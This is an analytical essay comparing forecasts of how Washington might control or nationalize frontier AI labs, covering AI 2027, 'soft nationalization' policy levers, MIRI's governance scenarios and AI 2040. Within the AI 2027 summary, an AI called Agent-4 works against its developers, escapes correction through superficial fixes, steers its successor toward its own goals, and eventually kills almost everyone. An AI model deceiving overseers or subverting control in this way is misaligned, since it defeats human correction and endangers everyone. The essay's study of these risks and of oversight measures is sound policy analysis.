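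Allied governments know very little at this stage. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so it does not have to share Agent-3 while the model stays in-house.

In July the trailing labs ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because the company already has the president's support. OpenBrain then puts Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, on sale only a week after giving it to outside evaluators. Their early results suggest that it could be extremely dangerous in the hands of terrorists, and the government thinks that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. But the model runs on OpenBrain's servers, where its safeguards are hard to get around.

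*AI 2027* mentions no licence or official approval for this release. By the summer of 2027 the government is helping to guard OpenBrain's data centers and vetting its employees, but the company still decides what to train and sell. The scenario skips licensing, which many people would expect well before a joint management committee.

In AI 2027, the White House grasps the scale of the intelligence explosion in August 2027. Officials could think of AI systems as good personal assistants when they only doubled or tripled the pace of research, but now the systems make it 25 times faster. Defense officials are asking whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence or whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenseless. The government tightens chip export controls, orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections, and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese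 spy. It also begins giving close allies useful information and limited access to Agent-3.

In the same month, the White House prepares several emergency plans. If America's lead is in danger, the White House could use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. It has the Pentagon plan attacks on Chinese data centers as a last resort. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI system escapes human control, and it agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centers. Diplomats also study a possible arms control treaty, but the administration would rather increase its lead.

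Most of this planning treats China as the danger. The intelligence agencies worry about a rogue AI mainly because it might ally with a foreign adversary. So when OpenBrain's researchers raise the alarm a month later, few officials have thought much about a model that could cause trouble without foreign help.

### The leaked memo and the Oversight Committee

In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend, and is working against them. The team circulates a memo and asks the company to stop using the model until more is known. The company's leaders take an interest, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

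In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and safety researchers, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments discover that the United States had been showing them obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of creating rogue AGI and call for a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join the call.

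When the leak happens, the administration is already nervous because the speed of AI progress has repeatedly surprised it over the past year. Officials fear that the model is out of control and that job losses will get worse. They also think OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and that its aims may not match the country's.

In AI 2027, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee through which several government employees manage OpenBrain jointly with the company's leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense protests by OpenBrain's employees. It tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and is now under proper government oversight.

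Officials create the committee by amending the 2026 contract, which covered services such as data analysis. The amendment requires the company's signature, but no new law or emergency powers. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, OpenBrain signs because its leaders want to keep the president's favor. In about a year, the contract has become the basis for shared management of the world's most powerful company.

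This last step depends on the researchers noticing the misalignment and somebody then leaking it, and either could easily fail to happen. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4, and the clearance process in May removed some of the most likely whistleblowers. If the researchers had an even chance of noticing, and somebody then had an even chance of leaking the memo, the scandal would happen in one case out of four. Without it, officials might still act because of job losses or OpenBrain's growing power, but nothing in the story suggests they would do so by October.

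### The committee's two votes

The worried researchers ask the new committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which OpenBrain gives Agent-4 more safety training, monitors it better and continues at almost full speed.

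AI 2027 splits into two endings at a committee vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members would have to change their votes to turn one result into the other, because a single change would produce a tie.

AI 2027 doesn't say how the officials and the executives each voted, so it doesn't support the idea that officials would be more cautious. Its summary says that both the company's leaders and the senior defense officials involved in the decision stand to lose a lot of power by slowing down. It also reports, from its authors' personal conversations, that most people at frontier AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the committee members' own fear of misalignment lead to the cautious vote. Without the leak, there would probably have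 been no committee in October and no public pressure to swing its vote.

### The race ending

In the race ending, the government keeps its seats on the committee but soon has little influence. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 helps build its successor, Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's goals. The committee likes Agent-5's results and sees a chance to beat China, so it lets OpenBrain give the model more autonomy. When China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

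By the end of December, cabinet members, military leaders and powerful members of Congress are consulting Agent-5 directly, many of them for hours a day. The Oversight Committee is about two months old. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. The armed forces adopt Agent-5 widely in 2028, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone.

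The race ending is the main forecast in *AI 2027*, since *AI 2027* includes the slowdown ending partly to show a more hopeful outcome. In the race ending, the government runs OpenBrain jointly with the company's executives, while rival labs remain separate and the Defense Production Act plays no part. This is much weaker government control than The Project in *Situational Awareness*.

### Five labs give up their compute

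The slowdown ending contains the story's most forceful use of state power. After the vote, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. This increases the number of alignment experts on the project fivefold, and they soon find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can check, but it speeds up research only about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain has spent October training a less capable model than the one it had in September, and DeepCent is catching up.

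In August the White House plans for a threat to the American lead, though it probably does not expect America's own caution to be the cause. In November the president negotiates with the heads of the other American AGI companies, who want to keep their power and rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than OpenBrain does. They agree to support "a form of soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

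The shares of the world's AI compute change as follows.

| Holder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other US owners | 50% | 20% |
| China | 10% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 20% |

The United States has about 70% of the total throughout. OpenBrain begins with 20 points, which leaves 50 with other American owners. It gains 30 of these points and ends up with

20 + 30 = 50.

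The remaining 20 percentage points of the American share stay outside the pool because some of this compute sits in small, scattered clusters, some runs critical applications, and some would be too hard to bring up to the necessary security standard. So even with the companies' cooperation, the government can pool only about five sevenths of the country's compute.

OpenBrain had twice as much compute as DeepCent before the transfer (20 points to 10) and five times as much after it (50 to 10). AI 2027 counts all of China's compute as DeepCent's in these ratios, although, according to a note, only about 75% of it was working for DeepCent in August. Using that share would give DeepCent 7.5 points and raise the later ratio to almost seven to one.

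This advantage in compute produces a much smaller advantage in research. In December the two sides have AI systems of similar ability. By February 2028 OpenBrain's newest model speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold, so OpenBrain's speedup is a third larger with five times the compute. Some of that lead comes from American cyberattacks, which by then are slowing China's progress by 40%. The takeover of the labs therefore mainly makes up for the time OpenBrain spent on safety. This fits Aschenbrenner's argument that a country can be careful only if it has a lead it can partly give up, although here the government gathers the resources only after the decision to be careful.

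AI 2027 says the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. It goes smoothly in the story because they accept token payments for their compute and don't sue. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure. The plan in August was to take the data centers, but by November it has become a sale, and the Act provides the legal form for a deal that the main parties have already accepted.

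The deal is strange for the companies' owners, because the chief executives give up very valuable assets in return for a share of power, while the shareholders get the token payments. AI 2027 leaves the shareholders out, though some would surely object, and a large investor might go to court even if the executives did not. Whether the Act would allow such a transfer is a separate legal question.

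### How the enlarged committee shares power

After the merger, the Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former rivals, and five to ten government officials, including the president. Many members have conflicts with one another, and a few fantasise about taking over the world.

The committee members' fear of each other shapes its rules. An AI system that follows orders needs a way to decide whose orders count. OpenBrain's models are supposed to follow the Spec, a document that sets out their goals and rules, and its vague wording seems to put the company's leadership at the top of the chain of command. An executive with the right access could secretly add an instruction that made the models loyal to him while they still appeared to serve the company and the government. If the same models later ran the armed forces, the person they were loyal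 to could control the country.

Any change to the Spec now needs the approval of the full committee. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether this means every member, which would let one person block a change, or a majority of the whole membership, which could still let a faction rewrite the rules. The Spec also prohibits the models from helping anyone change the goals of future AI systems without approval.

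Another rule ranks the orders that models receive, with formal committee decisions first, then orders from individual project leaders, then those from anyone else on the project. An order that the president gives on his own would presumably rank below a committee decision, which is unusual because a commander-in-chief does not normally share his authority with business executives.

The committee also gives its members, their staff and their AI assistants access to the logs of all interactions with the models, except consumers' conversations, which stay private. This exception adds little security risk because consumers don't have access to the most powerful models. Anyone who asks a model for help in plotting against a colleague therefore has to assume that the colleague will read the request.

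In March 2028, the vice president is running for president, and OpenBrain's latest model could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Because of the logs, no committee member can use it for this in secret, and the members don't all support the same candidate. After arguing about what to allow, they give both major parties the same access. Some agree out of principle, and others because they know a disappointed colleague could go to the press.

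The example shows that shared logs protect the committee's members from one another as long as some of them would object to what they read, but offer outsiders little protection if all the members want the same thing. Congress has no seat, and the public knows of the committee only as a group of experts that the vice president mentions without giving details. When his opponent says that Congress should control the AI systems, the vice president answers that it would be much too slow. AI 2027 gives the same reason for leaving Congress out of the story in February 2027. Its authors expect the committee would eventually have to give up its power or use it against democracy.

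In this ending, the committee keeps the election mostly fair, the vice president wins, and the AI systems make most people much richer. AI 2027 calls this a best guess at how humanity could "successfully muddle through". The ending depends on luck, optimistic technical assumptions and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

### China centralises more than a year earlier

China's leader begins to nationalize the country's AI research in mid-2026, before the Pentagon has signed its contract with OpenBrain. At first the companies only share information, but over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and pool their data, algorithms and compute. The government also sets up a secure development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge new data center and housing for researchers. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more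 than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

In AI 2027, China has a stronger reason than the United States to pool its AI companies' resources. It has about 12% of the world's AI compute in 2026, its best models are about six months behind OpenBrain's, and none of its companies has enough chips to compete alone. The American government can delay the decision because OpenBrain alone has twice DeepCent's compute. The government combines the American labs only in November 2027, and only in the ending where OpenBrain has lost its lead. Both governments pool their companies' resources when they fear falling behind. If that is right, a comfortable American lead makes a merger less likely.

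Centralisation helps China more with security than with research. The US attacks on DeepCent's systems in February 2027 achieve little because 40% of China's AI compute is already in the zone, cut off from outside networks. But in August DeepCent's research is still moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because DeepCent has fewer chips.

The Chinese and American timetables are hard to reconcile. The Chinese government, which has far more direct power over its companies, takes about a year to bring its researchers and compute together, while the American government does something similar with five large private companies in about a month. By then AI systems can do much of the technical work, and the executives have agreed to cooperate, but a month still looks very fast to merge thousands of people and many data centers with different equipment.

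State control doesn't make China careful, either. By January 2028 DeepCent knows about America's trouble with Agent-4 and suspects its own model has the same fault, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. The Party orders it to adopt a safety method that is supposed to cause little delay, and DeepCent's next model is also misaligned.

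## Soft nationalization through many partial controls

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president combines the leading American labs in about a month. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke consider such a merger unlikely in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), written for Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group. The paper came out less than three months after Aschenbrenner's essays and criticises them directly. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to add one control after another as its security worries grow, and to leave the labs in private hands unless all milder measures have failed.

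They call this process soft nationalization, as opposed to total nationalization, and they call the individual controls "policy levers". Their account is a prediction, like *AI 2027*, and they don't recommend any of the levers. They give no odds for the prediction and no dates for the overall process.

### Why they doubt a single project

Cheng and Katzke share most of Aschenbrenner's premises. They think that private American labs lead the field, that advanced AI will affect the balance of power, and that the US government cares a great deal about staying ahead of China. They conclude that the government will want more control over the labs, but they disagree with him about how much control it needs and could get.

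They see the industry's size as the main obstacle to consolidation. It has more than $1 trillion in private funding, tens of thousands of participants and effects across the whole economy, which they say makes it unlike nuclear research or any industry a government has nationalized before. In 2024 Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $3 trillion. The state could try to take only the AI labs inside these companies, but the companies have built their long-term plans around those labs, and shareholders would resist.

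They also think officials would see a takeover as a threat to America's lead, because it would remove competition and reduce the variety of research approaches. US governments have generally preferred private enterprise since the 1980s. That preference still has defenders, such as Adam Thierer in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But people who object to government control on principle tend to dislike licensing and compulsory audits too, so their influence would hold back many of the softer measures as well.

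The account's best argument is that a takeover would be unnecessary. If a combination of milder controls can keep the model weights secure and give the military what it wants, a government has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a merger.

The cost argument is stronger against state ownership than against The Project, because a government can merge research teams by contract without buying Google. Aschenbrenner expects the companies to keep their shareholders, and Cheng and Katzke concede in a note that he allows for defense contracts and voluntary agreements. The concern about lost competition does apply to The Project, since a merger would end the rivalry between the labs regardless of who owned the shares.

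The claim that the industry has no precedent is also open to dispute. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that frontier labs increasingly resemble traditional heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid capacity, gas turbines and huge amounts of computing equipment. The US government has redirected such assets in emergencies before, but usually by making it profitable for private companies to cooperate, which is closer to a soft lever than to a takeover.

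Cheng and Katzke cite General Motors in 2009 and the railway company Conrail in 1976 as examples of government ownership. Both companies were in deep financial trouble, and a state can buy such companies cheaply. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recommend a takeover in roughly those circumstances. If investors lost faith in the labs, price would no longer be much of an obstacle, even if AI had made no dramatic advance.

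### Thirteen sets of levers

The account lists 13 sets of levers, each running from mild to severe.

| Levers | What they let the state do | Range of options |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | See what a lab is doing | From monitoring of key data to officials based permanently in the lab |
| Management | Influence or make the lab's decisions | From advisers to government-appointed executives |
| Government projects | Direct research towards public goals | From one-off contracts to absorbing labs into a federal agency |
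| Development limits | Slow or stop the training of new models | From reporting milestones to a ban above some threshold |
| Customer limits | Keep models away from adversaries | From lists of major customers to a state agency as sole distributor |
| Use limits | Prevent particular applications | From reports of misuse to state approval of every use |
| Compute limits | Decide who can train large models | From a register of chips to state ownership of major clusters |
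| Personnel rules | Stop experts from leaking secrets or leaving | From security clearances to conscription |
| Research controls | Keep discoveries secret or claim them | From classifying some research to owning the lab's intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity rules | Make weights and code harder to steal | From reporting incidents to audits with simulated attacks |
| Containment rules | Limit what a running system can do | From isolated test environments to a federal off switch |
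| Shareholding | Gain votes, vetoes or a share of profits | From a minority stake to a full buyout |
| Profit and tax rules | Take part of the gains | From limits on moving profits abroad to caps on investors' returns |

Many of these levers have precedents in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases resident inspectors at power plants, and the Food and Drug Administration must approve new drugs. The joint management committee is modeled on the War Industries Board, which coordinated American industry during the First World War. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is a committee of this kind, which is one of four options in one of the 13 sets.

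Export rules are the obvious way to limit foreign customers. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of countries that depend on foreign AI, lists them among the existing ways a government could withdraw access to frontier models. Limits on foreign customers may therefore mainly affect allies without frontier labs of their own.

The size of a government's shareholding can be a misleading measure of its control, since a single "golden share" can carry a veto over major decisions. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) separates the forms of ownership that redistribute AI's economic gains from those that strengthen public oversight. The profit and tax rules redistribute gains more than they increase government control, and they have little to do with the national security concerns that supposedly drive soft nationalization.

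Compute limits could lead to a single project without a government takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the same observation about the Defense Production Act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international version, in which a public-private partnership among allies could get the most advanced chips first, and eventually all of them. The number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one.

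The list therefore includes most of what Aschenbrenner predicts. A government that absorbed the labs into an agency, owned the big clusters and employed the researchers would go further than The Project. Cheng and Katzke disagree with Aschenbrenner about the order of events. They think the government will start with mild options and go further only when those fail to meet its security goals.

### Three example scenarios

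The account presents three short hypothetical scenarios to show how levers might combine. It does not say that any of them is likely.

In the low-control scenario, set in early 2027, China and Saudi Arabia offer top AI researchers salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, paid upfront. American labs pay mostly in shares that are hard to sell, and hundreds of researchers leave. The US government responds with measures that greatly restrict some lab employees but barely restrict the labs themselves. It requires key researchers to work for organisations based in the United States and bars them from travelling to certain countries. It also places liaison officers in the labs, initially to identify the people these rules should cover, and funds joint research that pays researchers millions upfront.

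The medium-control scenario begins in late 2029, when intelligence agencies learn that China is close to fielding swarms of autonomous combat drones. The news leaks and alarms the public. Washington has left AI mostly to the market and is behind. It invests in a development partnership and makes the labs devote substantial resources to military AI. Key staff need security clearances, and sharing research outside allied countries becomes much harder. Government representatives join the labs' boards, and anyone who wants the newest chips needs a permit. The labs remain separate companies, but officials now influence what they build, who works on it and what equipment they use.

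In 2035, in the high-control scenario, a biotech startup develops an AI technique for designing vaccines. The technique also makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups or even individuals. The government buys the startup at its current valuation, makes its staff government employees and moves them into a national AI agency. It takes ownership of the intellectual property, keeps the technology for its own use, bans private research on the technique and requires licenses for work in related fields.

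These scenarios do little to address the central disagreement. The only company the government takes over is a startup, which costs far less than Google and has far fewer shareholders to sue. None of the three involves an intelligence explosion, which is when Aschenbrenner thinks separate private labs would become intolerable. The crises are also two to six years apart, so the government has time to see whether one set of controls works before it needs another.

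### How Washington might respond to a model that can hack critical systems

Suppose a lab discovers that its unreleased model can break into the control systems of power grids, and tells the government. Cheng and Katzke don't work through this case, but the levers they describe suggest how it might go.

Officials first demand early access to the model and station a liaison at the lab to learn how serious the danger is. They then try to prevent theft by requiring security clearances for everyone with access to the weights and auditing the lab's defences. The lab still wants to sell the model, so the government approves a list of customers, perhaps starting with electricity companies that want to find weaknesses in their own systems. Meanwhile, the Defense Department partners with the lab to develop a version for its cyber units.

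Some months later, a second lab builds a model with the same abilities. Rules negotiated with one company are no longer enough, so the government starts to require a licence for every training run above a certain size. If a lab refuses to cooperate, or spies steal the weights anyway, officials can demand seats on its board or restrict its supply of chips. If neither happens, they may never go beyond licensing. At the end, the labs still have separate owners, staff and research programmes.

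Under The Project, the same discovery would help convince officials that private companies should not build the next model at all, and the officials would bring the leading labs together in one secure effort.

The case is no longer purely hypothetical. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected organisations, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

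### What would count against the forecast

A theory of gradual control can easily fit any outcome. Cheng and Katzke describe a spectrum from "soft touch" regulation to de facto government ownership, and allow for total nationalization as a last resort. Light regulation and heavy control would therefore both seem to confirm the forecast, and even a complete takeover might not refute it.

Soon after publication, one reader pointed out that the government regulates most American industries without having softly nationalized them, and argued that contracts and some kinds of oversight should not count as soft nationalization. A co-author agreed about many of the individual levers and said the term "definitely breaks down on a case-by-case basis".

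A stricter definition would make the forecast testable. For example, soft nationalization could mean that officials can block a training run or a release at most of the leading labs, while those labs still have private owners and compete with one another. This definition would exclude voluntary testing as too weak a form of control and a merger of the labs as too strong.

On this definition, the forecast fails if the government merges the labs before it has seriously tried milder controls. It also fails if several alarming events pass, such as the theft of a leading model or a major AI-enabled cyberattack, and officials still can't block anything. A long run of reversals would also count against the forecast, since it predicts progressively greater control. Within five months of publication, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that made labs report large training runs. A single reversal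 is weak evidence against a trend, but it shows that a change of president can undo a control even while AI is advancing quickly.

A forecast can also be wrong about the government's motives. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government owns shares and describes the stakes as bids for control. In June 2026, The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* covered reported talks about stakes in OpenAI and other labs. If the government bought such stakes mainly to make money, Cheng and Katzke would have identified the right policy tool but been wrong about why officials used it.

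Many of the early signs can't settle the dispute, because The Project would probably begin with partial controls too. Suppose someone thinks the two forecasts equally likely, and expects compulsory testing by 2027 with a probability of 90% if gradual control is right and 80% if The Project is coming. When compulsory testing arrives, their confidence in gradual control should rise only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

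These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. Events that are much more likely under one forecast than the other, such as a merger right after a crisis, are far better evidence of which forecast is right, but they may come too late to help anyone plan.

### The debate since 2024

The most important early objection was that the account treats AI as an ordinary technology. The reader who raised it thought that if the US government became very worried about superintelligence, it would get around the legal and economic obstacles, and the result would be full nationalization or something practically the same.

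One author answered that owning AI is different from controlling it. The government may want control only over areas such as cyberwarfare, weapons and China's access, in which case ownership would add little. The author added that even if full nationalization eventually came, officials might need three to five years to become as concerned as AI safety researchers already were, and would try many of the softer levers during that time.

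Under the second answer, the forecast depends on the speed of AI progress. Slower progress would favour gradual control. At the pace of *AI 2027*, officials might have adopted only their first few controls when the intelligence explosion begins. They would then have to either leave the labs mostly alone or take a drastic step, and the account offers little guidance on which they would choose.

Another reader wondered whether the government could gain much the same power over a lab informally, without announcing it. This is plausible, but it would make the forecast even harder to check, because outsiders could not tell whether a lab agreed with officials or was obeying them.

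Katzke has since argued, in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024), that a national race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. The paper starts from Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. If China believes this too, it has a reason to attack or sabotage an American project. A system that powerful would also be disastrous if it escaped control, and even if it didn't, the few people in charge of it could overturn American democracy.

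The 2024 account assumed that the United States would not slow down without an international agreement that included rivals such as China. Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is achievable. In their simple model, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone scores 2, and its rival scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

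10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. The threshold is low because the model assumes that a race is terrible even for the winner. A president who expected to win safely would assign different scores. The paper is therefore better evidence about what a government should do than about what it will do.

The Cairo Review supports the gradual forecast, stating that "Soft nationalization is already underway." In its account, the government first gets to see what the labs are doing, then requires its permission for some training and deployment, and then integrates the labs into classified work. Formal nationalization becomes a serious option only after those stages disappoint the government, or after a crisis. In this view, the most likely result is private companies that operate like the defense industry, with security clearances, compulsory reporting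 and government priority in emergencies.

The claim that soft nationalization is already happening depends on a loose definition. The June 2026 executive order that the essay discusses rejected licensing and made early government access voluntary. The government's temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 the same month is stronger evidence, because the company had judged the model ready for release.

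The Cairo Review essay also considers cloud providers, which Cheng and Katzke largely overlooked. It suggests that these companies may become "quasi-regulators" because the labs depend on them to train and run their models. Amazon's cloud business, for example, reportedly alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5. The essay also predicts that control will grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. If so, officials may first use the controls they can apply quickly, whether or not those are the mildest.

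## Scenarios that treat the government's role as a choice

Aschenbrenner, the *AI 2027* team, and Cheng and Katzke all try to predict what Washington will do about AGI. Other writers lay out several courses it could take and argue for one of them. The most detailed such work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Both nonprofits expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, and they describe a national AGI project but prefer other options to it.

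### Four roles for Washington

MIRI did mostly technical AI safety research until it turned mainly to policy in 2023 and 2024. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, sorts the possible responses to advanced AI into four scenarios and lists about 400 research questions they raise. The team rates each scenario on four dangers: losing control of AI, misuse by groups such as terrorists, war between great powers, and "lock-in", such as a global dictatorship that nobody can remove.

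| Scenario | What the US government does | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | Takes control of AI development and races to superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Leaves companies in charge, perhaps helping with security | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Threatens to disrupt rivals' AI projects and faces the same threat | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
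| Off Switch and Halt | Helps build the means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, then uses them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgements. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would rate the first column differently, and much of the case against the National Project depends on that column.

The National Project draws on Aschenbrenner's forecast and on ideas from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It begins with measures that the government had partly adopted by 2025, such as export controls on chips. Over the next few years, officials come to take human-level AI seriously, and their control of domestic AI development becomes more direct. MIRI's team leaves open whether the government centralises all frontier development, backs a single company or finds some other arrangement.

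The National Project aims to keep powerful AI away from China, other hostile states and terrorists, and to build superintelligence, probably by automating AI research first. If the superintelligence "miraculously" did what its developers intended, the United States could use it to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. It could then shut down competing projects and perhaps force other nations into an international order under American leadership. The team expects other governments to find the project very alarming, partly because it is a plan to control AI everywhere.

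MIRI's team points out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years. The same share of a roughly $30 trillion economy would be about $150 billion a year. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions, so neither project is a precedent for spending on that scale.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists seven ways the project could fail. China could overtake the United States. Dangerous capabilities could spread to terrorists, or the race could start a war. Progress could stop for lack of chips or because current methods reach their limits. The AI could be misaligned. Even an aligned superintelligence might not give a decisive advantage, for example because it couldn't prevent a rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Finally, someone could use the AI to seize power, or officials could be so afraid of this that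 they never used it.

To succeed, the project has to avoid all seven failures. If they were independent, even a 90% chance of avoiding each one would give it only about a 48% chance of success. But some failures are much worse than others. If AI progress stalls, the country has wasted a lot of money, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. A low chance of success is therefore a weaker argument against the project than a high chance of the worst failures would be.

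The team considers the project unlikely to reach its goals and too dangerous to attempt, but thinks the US government is likely to attempt it, so it looks for ways to make the attempt somewhat safer. One hope is that the project could change course. A government that had centralised AI development would have fewer developers to stop, and its export controls and security measures would help enforce a halt. The team leaves open how officials would recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous.

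Light-Touch is close to the world of 2025. The government may require better security and help companies achieve it, but chief executives and boards decide what to build. MIRI's team expects this to last for a while but not indefinitely, because private companies will eventually build systems too important to national security for the government to stay out. The team finds it "difficult to tell stories where the government does not become more involved". In the meantime, labs race one another and foreign states steal their models.

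Threat of Sabotage resembles "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a strategy Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. The United States and China keep each other's AI below some danger threshold by threatening to disrupt any project that goes further. This scenario could develop from Light-Touch or a National Project once rivals became worried enough. It works only if each country can see what the other is building and stop it in time. American labs would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that China could no longer observe and sabotage them. In most other scenarios, the government first makes the labs as secure as it can.

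The team recommends the Off Switch, in which the United States and other countries would create the legal powers, monitoring and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and decide separately whether to use them. The team admits that there is not enough political will for a halt, so it asks governments to preserve the option. A frightening accident, such as a misaligned AI escaping from its developer and trying to gain power, might create that will. In that case, governments would deal with the emergency, pause development for months or years, and then set up a moratorium that could last decades.

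A US-only pause could help for a short time because most frontier development happens in the United States, but a long halt would need global enforcement. The team cites the treaties on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as partial precedents, but concedes that the banned technologies often had modest short-term benefits, while AI would be extremely useful before development had to stop.

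The Off Switch is hard to place on the scale from briefings to state ownership, because the government would own no labs and train no models, yet could forbid any company from doing so.

### What makes Washington act in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published its own set of options in July 2026. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported this as advice to "slow everything down". In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls Plan A a recommendation and says superintelligence would have come in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments.

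Thomas Larsen led the work and wrote the scenario with five colleagues, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They call their method "scenario scrutiny". As Lawfare explains in an interview with Kokotajlo, this means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work in practice.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that the writers decided the American government would make only good choices. Every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart the United States when it has a reason to. China's actions in the story are therefore meant as predictions, but the president's decision to pursue Plan A is not evidence of what a real president would do.

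The events leading up to that decision are closer to a forecast. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarises them year by year. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028 the data centers under construction cost twice as much as the US military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029 the new president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end".

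AI doesn't have to be superhuman to have this effect. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo says that AI agents in the story's 2028 still need people to manage them. Politicians start paying attention because the companies are growing so rich and workers are starting to feel the effects. Alexander also mentions several "Mythos moments", named after Anthropic's model, which convince officials that they are losing control of events. *Total research transparency would be nice* also attributes the demand for a deal to such moments and to anxiety about jobs.

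In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the trigger is partly a spy scandal, and in *AI 2027* it is a leaked memo. In Plan A, it is largely an election. The president takes office with public support for drastic action, which the officials in the other two scenarios lack. But this means the plan depends on when the public becomes alarmed. If that happened in 2029, the next presidential election would be three years away.

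### The deal with China

The president's advisers warn that if the United States slows down alone, China will overtake it. The president therefore proposes that both countries regulate AI together. China accepts because it shares many of the American worries, including job losses and rogue AI, and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Neither side trusts the other, so the first steps are crude but easy to check. Large data center owners and their suppliers, including chip factories, publicly declare their major purchases and sales. Each country sends inspectors to the other's facilities. All new training runs pause, though companies can keep running existing models for customers. Within a year most of the world has joined, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

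Governments can track chips because so few companies make the most advanced ones. According to Hamamoto, the declarations begin with companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. That much would cost about $100 million. Within a year the Consortium has accounted for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1% of compute can't be traced through sales records. Inspectors find half of this using satellite images, and the governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

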